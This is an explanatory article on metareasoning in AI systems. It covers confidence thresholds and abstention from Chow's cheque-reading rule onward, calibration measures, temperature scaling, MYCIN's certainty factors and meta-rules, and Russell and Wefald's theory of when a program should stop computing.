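# Metareasoning in AI systems: programs that check their own confidence before they act

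## How a program can judge its own answers

Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning. In artificial intelligence, the term covers programs that assess their own work and use the assessment to decide whether to answer, keep working, ask a person for help, or say nothing. Engineers were designing machines that do this decades before the language models behind today's chatbots, and the simplest version needs very few parts.

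A program that reads handwritten digits on bank forms computes a probability for each digit from 0 to 9 and picks the most probable one. For one image, it might give 7 a probability of 0.62 and 1, the runner-up, a probability of 0.31. An ordinary program would output the 7, but a metareasoning program first treats the 0.62 as a confidence score, a number for how likely its answer is to be right, and compares it with a threshold that its operators set in advance, such as 0.9. Because 0.62 is below the threshold, the program withholds the answer, which is called abstention, and sends the form to a clerk. If the largest probability for the next form is 0.98, the program records the digit.

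The extra step is a single comparison, but it adds two problems to the task of reading digits. Someone has to choose the threshold and check whether answers scored 0.62 are right about 62% of the time.

### The object level and the meta level

The usual vocabulary comes from the psychology of memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) split mental processes into two levels, using terms from the mathematician Hilbert and the philosopher Carnap. The object level does the task, which for the program above means turning an image into a digit. The meta level monitors that work by receiving information from the object level, and controls it by starting, continuing or stopping something there. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. In the digit reader, monitoring means passing the 0.62 to the comparison step, and control means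 deciding to hold the 7 back.

The meta level contains a model of the object level, but not vice versa. The system needs both monitoring and control. Control alone provides no information about the work it is supposed to steer, and Nelson and Narens compare monitoring without control to a spy who can observe events but never affect them. In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) apply the same standard to generative AI, counting monitoring as metacognitive only if the system can use its findings in a later evaluation or decision. A program that prints a confidence figure under every answer but behaves the same regardless of the figure would not meet this standard.

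"Metacognition" is a term from psychology for both knowledge of one's own thinking and the regulation of it. "Metareasoning" comes from computer science, and Ji and colleagues trace it to papers by Russell and Wefald from 1989 and 1991 on when a further step of computation is worthwhile. "Metaknowledge" means knowledge about one's own knowledge, such as which facts or rules one has and how reliable they are. The term appears mostly in the literature on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The digit reader would have some metaknowledge if it stored the fact that it often confuses 1s with 7s.

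AI research has so far done more on monitoring than on control. Shakarian (2026), in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, describes many ways of detecting a model's errors but very little work on allocating effort or deciding whether to continue with a problem. He also gives a reason not to judge a detector in isolation. In one system for mathematical problems, fewer than half of the alarms pointed to real errors (a precision of 0.488), yet the system reached an accuracy of 0.877 because an alarm only prompted a stronger model to make corrections. False alarms are tolerable when they only lead to a second look, but they would do much more harm if every alarm meant discarding the answer.

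People also seem to use something like a threshold. In Nelson and Narens's account, a person who has recalled a possible answer checks their confidence in it against a threshold before saying it aloud, and rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones can move that threshold. In recall tests, marijuana increases the number of wrong answers people give and high altitude on Mount Everest reduced it, but neither changed how often people recalled the right answer. What a person can remember is therefore separate from how readily they answer. The same is true of programs, so an engineer can change how readily a program answers without changing what it has learned.

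### Setting the threshold from costs

The right threshold depends on what is at stake. Suppose that a right answer gains G, a wrong answer loses L, and silence scores 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, then answering is worth, on average,

pG − (1 − p)L.

The program should answer when this exceeds 0, the value of silence. Rearranging gives the condition

p > L / (G + L).

The confidence threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss from a wrong answer to the gain from a right one. If the two are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If the loss is three times the gain, the threshold is 0.75, and if it is nine times the gain, the threshold is 0.9. In the last case, nine right answers gain as much as one wrong answer loses, so a program that is right nine times in ten breaks even.

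Declining to answer usually costs money, because a clerk has to be paid to take over the form. If each referral costs c, the program should answer whenever p exceeds (L − c) / (G + L). With G at 1, L at 9 and c at 1, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.8. These quantities express how much somebody minds a mistake and don't come from the images or the program's training, so two banks with the same software could reasonably choose different thresholds.

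C. K. Chow derived the general rule in 1957 at the Burroughs Corporation, for machines that read numerals in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents, and he returned to it in 1970 at IBM. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprints both papers. Chow assigned one cost to a misreading, a smaller one to a reject (a character the machine declines to read) and the smallest to a correct reading. The machine works out how probable each character is, given the signal from the read head, and takes the largest of these probabilities. It should accept the character if that probability is at least

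(cost of error − cost of reject) / (cost of error − cost of correct reading).

If the loss is L for an error, 0 for a reject and −G (a gain) for a correct reading, this becomes L / (G + L).

Chow proved that no other rule with the same share of rejects makes fewer errors. Rejecting a character whose reading has probability p of being right removes, on average, 1 − p errors, so a machine that can reject only a fixed number of characters should reject those with the lowest p. Chow's 1970 paper examines the tradeoff between errors and rejects in more detail. With a threshold of 0.9, the error rate among accepted characters cannot exceed 10%. Each further reject prevents fewer errors on average. At a threshold of 0.9, the next character rejected has a 90% chance of having been read correctly, so the clerk would mostly be redoing correct work. Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated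 from the reject rates at different thresholds, in principle without checking the readings one by one.

These results rest on the strong assumption that the machine has the true probabilities of each character occurring and of each way that dirt, wear and electrical noise can distort it. The single threshold also requires every misreading to be equally harmful. Chow gave a more general rule for unequal harm, remarking that reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. He also wrote that a realistic estimate of the noise is usually hard to obtain.

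Real programs have only estimates of the probabilities, and they commonly put these into the formula as if they were the true values. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* calls this the plug-in rule. The proof no longer holds when estimates are used. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed, using remote-sensing images, that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. How well a threshold works therefore depends on how good the score is, and a score can be good in two different senses.

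### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of answers scored 0.8, for example, are right. It discriminates if right answers tend to receive higher scores than wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other.

A program that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated. But its scores are useless for deciding when to abstain, because right and wrong answers get the same score, so any threshold would either accept them all or reject them all. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, makes the same point with a model that has 30% accuracy and reports 30% confidence on every question. A program that gives 0.99 to all its right answers and 0.95 to all its wrong ones has the opposite problem. Its discrimination is perfect, so a threshold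 of 0.97 would remove every error, but the 0.95 is badly misleading if taken at face value, since every answer with that score is wrong.

The standard measure of calibration is calibration error, and the standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To compute calibration error, one sorts the answers into groups by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Zero is ideal. A known weakness is that the result depends somewhat on how one draws the groups. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The program that always reports 0.7 has a calibration error of 0 and an AUROC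 of 0.5.

Psychologists found the same division in people. Nelson and Narens note that a person's confidence can rank answers perfectly and still be too high throughout. They cite earlier work that called this ranking ability "resolution" and treated it as more fundamental than getting the overall level of confidence right. Studies usually find that people are overconfident. In one experiment, Nelson and Narens told students to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, and the students then recalled 49% of the items.

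Recent studies of language models emphasize different measures. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports AUROC alongside calibration error, because a model could reach a calibration error of zero by stating its average accuracy every time. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), which studies models that write out long working before they answer, uses AUROC because the confidence these models state is often on the wrong scale. Which measure matters more depends on how the operator sets the threshold. Calibration is necessary if the threshold comes from the cost formula, which requires a true probability. If the operator can instead test thresholds on a few thousand questions with known answers and pick the best one, a good ranking is enough.

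### Ten answers at three thresholds

A small invented example shows how the quantities fit together. A program answers ten questions, with these scores and outcomes.

| Score | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Seven answers are right and the average score is 0.70, so on average the program is neither overconfident nor underconfident. A threshold determines which questions the program answers. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The last three columns below give the total points at G = 1 for the three penalties considered earlier.

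| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Points, L = 1 | Points, L = 3 | Points, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% | 4 | −2 | −20 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 2 | 90% | 22% | 5 | 1 | −11 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 10% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the threshold rises, the program makes fewer mistakes and answers fewer questions. Each threshold scores highest in the column where the formula recommends it: 0.5 for a penalty of 1 per mistake, 0.75 for a penalty of 3, and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. With only ten real answers, chance would often break this pattern, but over a long run it must hold for any calibrated score, because the derivation compares these averages. At the 0.9 threshold, the program avoids a penalty of 9 but also gives up six correct answers.

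The same ten answers are enough to measure the score's quality. There are 21 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher score in 16 of them, so AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76. For calibration error, the answers fall into three groups by score: six above 0.75, three between 0.5 and 0.75, and one below 0.5. The top group averages 0.84 and is right 83% of the time. The middle group averages 0.58 and is right 67% of the time, and the single answer in the bottom group scores 0.22 and is wrong. The average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by group size, is about 0.05. A constant score of 0.7 would have a calibration error of exactly 0, but it would earn nothing when L is 3 because it would never reach the threshold of 0.75.

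Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, describe ways to choose a balance between coverage and selective risk. One can set the highest acceptable risk and maximize coverage, fix the coverage and minimize risk, or assign a penalty to abstention, as Chow did. A hospital might start from a tolerable error rate, whereas an office with two clerks would have to start from the number of forms they can handle. Engineers usually set the threshold on a held-out set, which contains examples with known answers that were not used in training, because scores on the training examples can look better than they should.

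### From raw outputs to probabilities

The digit reader began with ten probabilities, which a neural network has to compute from raw numbers called logits. Its last layer gives one logit for each option, and a logit can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts logits into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A language model does the same with a much longer list of options, called tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a probability of coming next in the text.

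Softmax makes the numbers add up to 1 but does not ensure that they match the frequency of right answers, and for neural networks they often did not. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration had worsened as networks became more accurate. It recommended temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by the same positive number, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature of 2 turns the logits above into 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities into 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. This lowers the program's confidence, but its answers and accuracy stay the same because the most probable answer does not change. A temperature below 1 raises its confidence instead.

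In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace temperature scaling, a way of adjusting a model's confidence, to a statistical test that Cox published in 1958. They explain that engineers now fit the temperature by taking fresh examples with known answers and choosing the value under which the model gives those answers the highest overall probability. With only one number to fit, the method is hard to get badly wrong. But if the model happens to make no mistakes on the fresh examples, the best-fitting temperature is zero, and the adjusted model becomes completely certain of every answer. This can easily happen when there are few examples. One safeguard that Mattei and Loureiro mention is to forbid any temperature that would make the model more confident than it was before.

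In a language model, the probability of the next token differs from the probability that an answer is true. A model may divide its probability among several wordings of one correct answer, so that each wording looks doubtful. Mattei and Loureiro therefore separate calibration on the next token from calibration on the answer to a question. They report that models are fairly well calibrated in both senses after their initial training on large amounts of text, but that both later training by reinforcement learning (rewarding the outputs people want) and long written reasoning disrupt this calibration.

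Rescaling scores without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged, along with the best coverage available at a given error rate. Temperature scaling keeps the order of the options within each question. With more than two options, it can somewhat change how questions rank relative to one another, but no temperature adds information about which answers are wrong. Grimbly tested seven small open models on multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages, using the probability of the chosen letter as the score. AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. When he required each model to make no more errors than it made in English, it could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Order-preserving recalibration reduced the calibration error but did not raise that share.

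The cause of the gap is unclear. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy fell to the level of the African languages, the difference in AUROC nearly disappeared, so the scores may rank hard questions badly in any language. When he compared questions of equal English difficulty, most of the difference remained, but the models were also less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty. Whatever the cause, a model used in a clinic or school would have to hand over more than nine questions in ten.

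### Five questions for every case

The digit reader is about the simplest example of metareasoning. Nine systems, from a 1970s medical program to the language models of 2026, follow the same outline but differ greatly in the details. They can be compared by asking five questions about each.

1. What is the score? It may be a probability, a tally of evidence, or a percentage that a language model states in words.
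2. How does the system compute it, and from what information?
3. Who sets the threshold, and do they derive it from costs, tune it on past data or simply pick a round number?
4. What happens below the threshold? The system may stay silent, ask a question, think for longer or pass the problem to someone else.
5. How well did the arrangement work, measured where possible by coverage and selective risk as well as by accuracy?

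## The medical program MYCIN and its cut-off for weak evidence

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. Researchers at Stanford University began the project in 1972, and *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) describes nearly a decade of experiments with it. Doctors often have to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to work from incomplete evidence. It asked the doctor fifty or more questions at a terminal, then printed a list of organisms to treat for, with a drug and a dose.

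MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of about 500 if-then rules that specialists had helped to write. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives an example. If an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen), there is "suggestive evidence" (strength 0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected every rule with a conclusion about identity and checked each rule's conditions. An unknown condition became a new goal with its own rules, and the program asked the doctor when the rules could not settle it. MYCIN normally tried all the relevant rules, because a single successful rule gave only partial evidence.

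### The arithmetic of certainty factors

MYCIN stored a confidence score, called the certainty factor, with each conclusion. It ranged from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). Shortliffe explains in *Details of the Consultation System* that 0 can mean either that there is no evidence or that the evidence for and against the conclusion balances.

Each uncertain rule also had a certainty factor, which its author chose. To pass certainty through a rule, MYCIN multiplied the two numbers:

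certainty of the conclusion = certainty of the premise × strength of the rule.

A premise with several conditions takes the certainty of the weakest one. In one of Shortliffe's examples, three conditions have certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, so the premise gets 0.6. The rule has a strength of 0.8, so the conclusion gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

If two rules support the same conclusion with certainties X and Y, the combined certainty is

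X + Y(1 − X).

The second rule adds a fraction Y of the gap between X and complete certainty. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and the total never exceeds 1.

MYCIN counted a condition as established only if its certainty was above 0.2. Otherwise it treated the condition as false, stopped checking the rest of the premise, and drew no conclusion from the rule.

Suppose a premise has a certainty of 0.3 and the rule has a strength of 0.6. The conclusion gets 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which is too weak to serve as a condition in a later rule, but MYCIN keeps it on record. If a second rule then contributes 0.1, the total becomes 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.262, which is strong enough. A later rule of strength 0.8 can now use the conclusion and produce a certainty of about 0.21. Without the second rule, the later rule would have produced nothing, although plain multiplication would have given 0.144.

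The cut-off caused trouble when evidence conflicted. MYCIN originally added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately and subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine fairly strong supporting rules could bring the first total to 0.999, but a single opposing rule of 0.8 then reduced the result to 0.199, just under the threshold. In about 1977, van Melle changed the formula for evidence of opposite signs to

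(X + Y) / (1 − the smaller of |X| and |Y|),

which gives more than 0.99 in the same case. Two negative values combine like two positive ones, with the sign reversed.

### Where the cut-off came from

Shortliffe writes that the team selected 0.2 empirically. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter on certainty factors in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, gives two practical reasons for a cut-off. Without one, a trace of evidence for a rule's first condition would make the program investigate the other conditions, often by asking the doctor more questions. This would also achieve little, because a conclusion can't be more certain than its premise. The threshold was therefore mainly a way to save work, and nobody derived it from the consequences of right and wrong answers. The team later discussed giving individual rules their own thresholds but never built this.

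A later Stanford program by Jerold Wallis extended this idea by multiplying the rule strengths along a chain before following it. If three rules of strength 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7 separate a fact from the goal, even complete certainty about the fact gives the goal a certainty of only 0.196. The program could skip asking the user about the fact, since no answer would raise the goal's certainty above 0.2 by that route.

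MYCIN accounted for the consequences of a wrong decision in the strengths of its rules. One rule suggests treating burn patients for *Pseudomonas*, although several other organisms can also infect burns. The specialists gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because its infections are often fatal and resist most common antibiotics. Chow's rule for reading cheques uses probability for the score and accounts for consequences separately, in the threshold. In MYCIN, a high certainty factor could mean that an organism was likely, that it was dangerous, or some of both.

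In February 1976, members of the project argued over what the cut-off meant. Victor Yu, a physician who was writing the rules for meningitis (an infection of the membranes around the brain), had given some of them strengths of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15. One such rule can't pass the 0.2 cut-off by itself, but three rules of 0.1 together reach 0.271. William Clancey, then a student on the project, objected that evidence too weak to count as known was hardly evidence. "Above that point I know something; below it I know nothing," he wrote of the cut-off. He suspected that Yu had split what should have been single rules into fragments that made sense only in combination.

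Yu replied that the small rules covered subtle clinical situations that the program would otherwise miss. He had used a cut-off of 0.2 because the existing system did. He had tuned his scale until it worked with that cut-off, and he offered to adjust his numbers to any other. Across MYCIN, the strengths of uncertain rules clustered around 0.8 and 0.2.

### Why certainty factors are not probabilities

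A certainty factor of 0.8 does not mean that a conclusion is right 80% of the time. In the definition that Shortliffe and Buchanan published in 1975, the certainty that evidence e lends to a hypothesis h is the share of the existing doubt that it removes:

(P(h given e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)).

If evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.8, it removes 0.3 of the 0.5 that was in doubt, so the certainty factor is 0.6. If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.8, the factor is about 0.8. The certainty factor is close to the final probability when the starting probability is small, as it usually is for one organism among many. But MYCIN also used certainty factors for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must start with a probability of 0.5 or higher.

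In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976), J. Barclay Adams of Massachusetts General Hospital found that much of MYCIN's model was equivalent to ordinary probability theory with an added assumption that the pieces of evidence are statistically independent. Medical evidence often isn't independent. Fever and a raised pulse, for instance, tend to occur together, so counting them as separate signs overstates the evidence for infection.

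Clancey had found a similar problem with an invented set of rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast of a 20% chance of rain supports rain at 0.1, many clouds support it at 0.1, and summer counts against it at −0.9. The formula then in use combined these into −0.71. Clancey would have said +0.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain mean much more to him in summer, when he expects neither. Each rule looks reasonable alone, but a formula that uses only the three numbers cannot account for how the facts behind them interact.

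In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), David Heckerman identified a more basic fault: the original definition of certainty factors is inconsistent with the formulas for combining them. For example, if a hypothesis starts at a probability of 0.5 and each of two pieces of evidence would alone raise it to 0.8, each piece has a certainty factor of 0.6. MYCIN combines these into 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84. If the two pieces are independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, then by probability theory each multiplies the odds by 4. Together they raise the odds from 1:1 to 16:1, which is a probability of 0.94. By the 1975 definition, the combined certainty factor should therefore be 0.88 rather than 0.84.

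To fix this, Heckerman kept the combining formulas but redefined the factors using the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If the ratio is λ, one definition that works for supporting evidence is 1 − 1/λ. Each piece of evidence above has a ratio of 4 and so a factor of 0.75. MYCIN's formula combines two of these into 0.9375, which is exactly 1 − 1/16. The new definition corrects the arithmetic, but the formulas still require independence. In an encyclopedia article, *The Certainty Factor Model*, Heckerman adds that the model can require even stronger independence assumptions than the simple probability methods its inventors had wanted to avoid. Shortliffe came to accept much of the criticism, and in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* he and Heckerman recommend belief networks, which represent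 the dependencies between facts explicitly and follow probability theory.

### How good the advice was

The Stanford team's main reply was that the program gave good advice anyway. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose the cases. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed a treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

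The specialists found MYCIN's treatment acceptable in 52 of 80 ratings, or 65%. The five faculty members scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, with an average of 55.5%, and the student scored 30%. A majority of the specialists accepted MYCIN's choice in seven of the ten cases, compared with an average of 4.4 cases for the faculty. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable organism, while the student failed to cover one in three cases. The patients' own doctors also covered every treatable organism, but they tended to prescribe several broad drugs at once. In six cases they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

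These results put MYCIN at about the level of the Stanford specialists. They are weak evidence that it was better, since it led the highest-rated faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, on ten patients. Yu and colleagues attributed its performance to its detailed and up-to-date medical knowledge. The study tested the program as a whole, so it couldn't show how much the certainty factors or the cut-off contributed.

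Clancey and Greg Cooper examined the certainty factors more directly in 1979. Using the same ten cases, they rounded the strength of every rule to a coarser scale and ran the program again. MYCIN normally divided the range from 0 to 1 into 1,000 steps. The table shows how many of the ten cases had different results when the scale had only a few steps.

| Steps between 0 and 1 | Size of each step | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
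|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 9 | 3 |

With five steps, the difference between 0.15 and 0.2 disappears, but each patient's treatment would have stayed the same. Even with two steps, where a rule of strength 0.2 drops to 0 and one of 0.8 rises to 1, the treatment changed in only three cases. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* attributes this stability partly to the structure of the rules. Chains of reasoning were short, many premises were fully certain, and often only one rule supported a given conclusion, so the program rarely had to multiply or combine uncertain numbers. Treatment was also stable because one antibiotic often works against many organisms, so a change in the list of organisms need not change the drug.

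This is a good defence of MYCIN but a limited one of certainty factors in general. According to the same chapter, if the program had been required to name a single best diagnosis, there would have been reason to doubt that the one with the highest certainty factor was the best. Clancey and Cooper also varied the rule strengths but not the cut-off, so their test does not show how the program would have behaved with a threshold of 0.1 or 0.4.

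### A program with a description of its own rules

A certainty factor carries very little information about the rules behind it. A value near 0 may mean that the program has no rules on a topic or that strong rules cancel out. Telling these apart takes metaknowledge, and Randall Davis, another member of the Stanford group, built TEIRESIAS to supply it. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes how TEIRESIAS helped medical experts find errors in MYCIN's rules and add new ones.

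Some of the metaknowledge took the form of meta-rules, which are rules about which other rules to try. For patients with a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule in Davis and Buchanan's *Meta-Level Knowledge* recommends, with a strength of 0.4, trying rules that mention the *Enterobacteriaceae*, a family of gut bacteria, before rules that mention gram-positive rods. Other meta-rules remove rules from the list. MYCIN ran the meta-rules for a goal first and then worked through the reordered or shortened list. A meta-rule selects rules by their contents, so it also covers rules that experts add later.

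Meta-rules concern a rule's usefulness, not its truth. A medically sound rule can still waste time on a particular patient if one of its conditions fails after a long investigation. The 0.2 cut-off also saved work, but it relied on a single number, regardless of where that number came from. Davis and Buchanan criticized a similar shortcut, in which a programmer gives some rules priority 6 and others priority 5. These numbers order the rules without recording why, and the intended order may be lost if someone later lowers the first group's priority for an unrelated purpose. A meta-rule includes the reason for the order, so the program can show it to a user and an expert can correct it. However, Davis and Buchanan gave no measurements of the time saved, and MYCIN was still small enough to try every relevant rule.

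TEIRESIAS also built rule models, statistical summaries of which conditions the rules on one topic usually contain and which conditions tend to occur together. In a session from December 1975, MYCIN had wrongly listed *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as a likely cause of a patient's infection and had missed two other organisms. Davis, playing the expert, traced the error to a missing rule and typed one in. The new rule concluded that the organism belonged to the *Enterobacteriaceae* if the patient had a primary infection of the blood and the culture came from a normally sterile site.

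TEIRESIAS compared the new rule with its model of existing rules about the category of an organism. Rules that mentioned the infection and the site of the culture usually also mentioned where the organism had entered the body, but the new rule did not. The program pointed this out and offered to add the condition, using the digestive tract as the entry point because it was listed in the patient's record. Davis accepted this but declined a second suggestion, that the rule should also draw a conclusion about the organism's identity. When TEIRESIAS reran the case, none of the three errors recurred.

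That suggestion depended on what the other rules contained, so no threshold on a certainty factor could have produced it. The demonstration was favorable to the method, though, because Davis had created the error by deleting an existing rule. The model also drew on only six rules, few enough for a coincidence to look like a pattern. Davis acknowledged that the method assumes the existing rules are correct and a good guide to future ones. If they are not, the program may keep misleading experts.

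Experts could also ask TEIRESIAS which subjects to add rules about. It ranked its rule models by the number and strength of the rules behind them and started with the weakest. For example, it reported that it had only two rules for identifying enterococcus. But the program had no measure of how many rules a subject needed, which Davis noted could range from three or four to more than a hundred.

Davis and Buchanan expected that adding more medical rules would eventually stop improving such programs, and that knowledge about how to use the rules would then matter more. In his 1990 book *Métaconnaissance*, the French computer scientist Jacques Pitrat argued more broadly that the future of artificial intelligence lay in programs that use metaknowledge to acquire, organize and apply their other knowledge. He wrote much of the knowledge in his own system, CAIA, as plain statements with no instructions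 for using them, and CAIA used further knowledge to turn these statements into working programs.

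## Programs that decide when to stop thinking

MYCIN's cut-off of 0.2 saved work by dropping weak lines of reasoning, but nobody had calculated how much work a line of reasoning was worth. That depends on how much the extra work is likely to improve the final decision and how much harm the delay would do. In the 1980s, several researchers built programs that made this comparison. Such a program treats each step of its own computation as an action it can choose to take, much as a doctor decides whether another laboratory test is worth delaying treatment. It keeps computing while the expected benefit of another step outweighs the harm of the delay, and then acts on the best answer it has.

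*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when Matheson applied Howard's theory of the value of information to computation. In the same year, the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using the idea to control a chess program's search. Good later named the goal "type II rationality", which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*). In 1987, Eric Horvitz studied "flexible" algorithms, whose results improve the longer they run, so a program can stop them at any point and still have a usable result. His program Protos monitored the progress of a calculation to decide when to stop it and act. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then developed a general theory, which they published in 1991 in the paper "Principles of Metareasoning"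 and the book *Do the Right Thing*.

### The value of one more step

The theory's central quantity is the value of a computation. As Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarizes the book's definition, it is

expected improvement in the chosen action − cost of the time taken.

Suppose a game program has found a move worth 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a certain win and 0 a certain loss. A rival move is equally likely to be worth 0.40 or 0.70, and one more step of search would reveal which. Without the step, the program plays the first move. With it, the program has a 50% chance of finding that the rival is worth 0.70 and switching to it, which gains 0.10. Otherwise, it keeps the first move and gains nothing. The average gain is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. If the extra time lowers the program's expected result by 0.02, the step has a net value of 0.03 and the program should take it.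 If the extra time lowers the result by 0.08, the net value is −0.03 and the program should move at once.

A thinking step is useful only if its result could change the program's action. If the rival move were worth either 0.10 or 0.59, the same step would resolve more uncertainty but would be useless, because the program would play the first move in both cases.

A program therefore can't decide when to stop from its confidence alone. In the original example, the program has a 50% chance of having already found the better move. That chance would be the same if the rival were worth either 0.59 or 0.61, but the step would then gain only 0.005 on average, because the worse move would be only slightly worse. Chow's rule for reading cheques could use probability as its score because he assumed that every misreading did the same harm. A program choosing among moves also has to estimate how much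 better the alternative might be.

The calculation assumes that the program's estimates are consistent over time. The rival's current estimate of 0.55 must equal the average of the two estimates that might replace it, because if another step were expected to raise the estimate, it should already be higher. Under this condition, further computation never makes the choice worse on average, so the only reason to stop is the time it takes.

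When several steps are available, Russell and Wefald's ideal program takes the one with the highest value, recalculates, and repeats until no step has a positive value. The score is the expected gain, and the threshold is the cost of time. Real programs can only approximate this ideal, because they can't know what a step will reveal without carrying it out. They have to estimate the likely results from experience with similar steps. Liu notes that the theory also simplifies the cost by assuming it depends only on how long the step takes, not on which action the program finally chooses.

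### Searching a game tree by expected gain

Russell and Wefald tested the theory on Othello, a two-player board game. Game programs of the time commonly used alpha-beta search, which examines every sequence of moves to a fixed depth except branches it can prove irrelevant. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) replaced the fixed depth with an algorithm called MGSS*, short for "meta-greedy single-step".

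1. The program lists its legal moves and some of the positions that could follow them. A formula called the evaluation function scores each position for how good it is for the program. The program assumes that the opponent will pick the reply with the lowest score, so each move gets the score of its worst known reply. The move with the highest score is the current choice.
2. For each position at the edge of this tree, the program estimates how far the score might shift if it looked one move deeper. It relies on statistics that the researchers gathered from Othello in advance.
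3. It works out how each shift would affect the scores of the moves at the top, and skips any position that could not change the current choice.
4. It calculates the value of examining each remaining position, which is the expected gain minus the cost of time.
5. It examines the position with the highest value, updates the tree and returns to step 2. Once no position has a positive value, it plays the current choice.

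For a position that follows a rival move, the expected gain in step 4 is

∫ (x − α) p(x) dx, over all x greater than α,

where α is the score of the current choice and p(x) is the probability density of the rival's new score. This extends the earlier example, in which the rival could have only two scores, to a whole range of them. Scores below α add nothing because the program would not switch. For a position that follows the current choice, the gain comes from discovering that the choice is worse than the runner-up.

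Step 3 can rule out many positions. Suppose the current choice scores 0.60 and the opponent has two known replies to a rival move, which lead to positions scoring 0.40 and 0.50. Even if closer inspection raised the 0.40 score, the rival move couldn't score above 0.50, because the opponent could pick the other reply. Raising the 0.50 score wouldn't help, because the opponent would still choose the 0.40 reply. The program can therefore skip both positions without calculating any probabilities.

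MGSS* soundly beat alpha-beta search while examining far fewer positions, although both used the same evaluation function. By 1991, Russell and Wefald estimated that it was about thirteen times as efficient as alpha-beta. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), which dates from about 1990, gives more detailed figures for an improved version, MGSS2, tested against alpha-beta searches of two depths.

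| Depth of alpha-beta search | Wins, MGSS2 | Wins, alpha-beta | Positions examined, MGSS2 | Positions examined, alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 moves | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 moves | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

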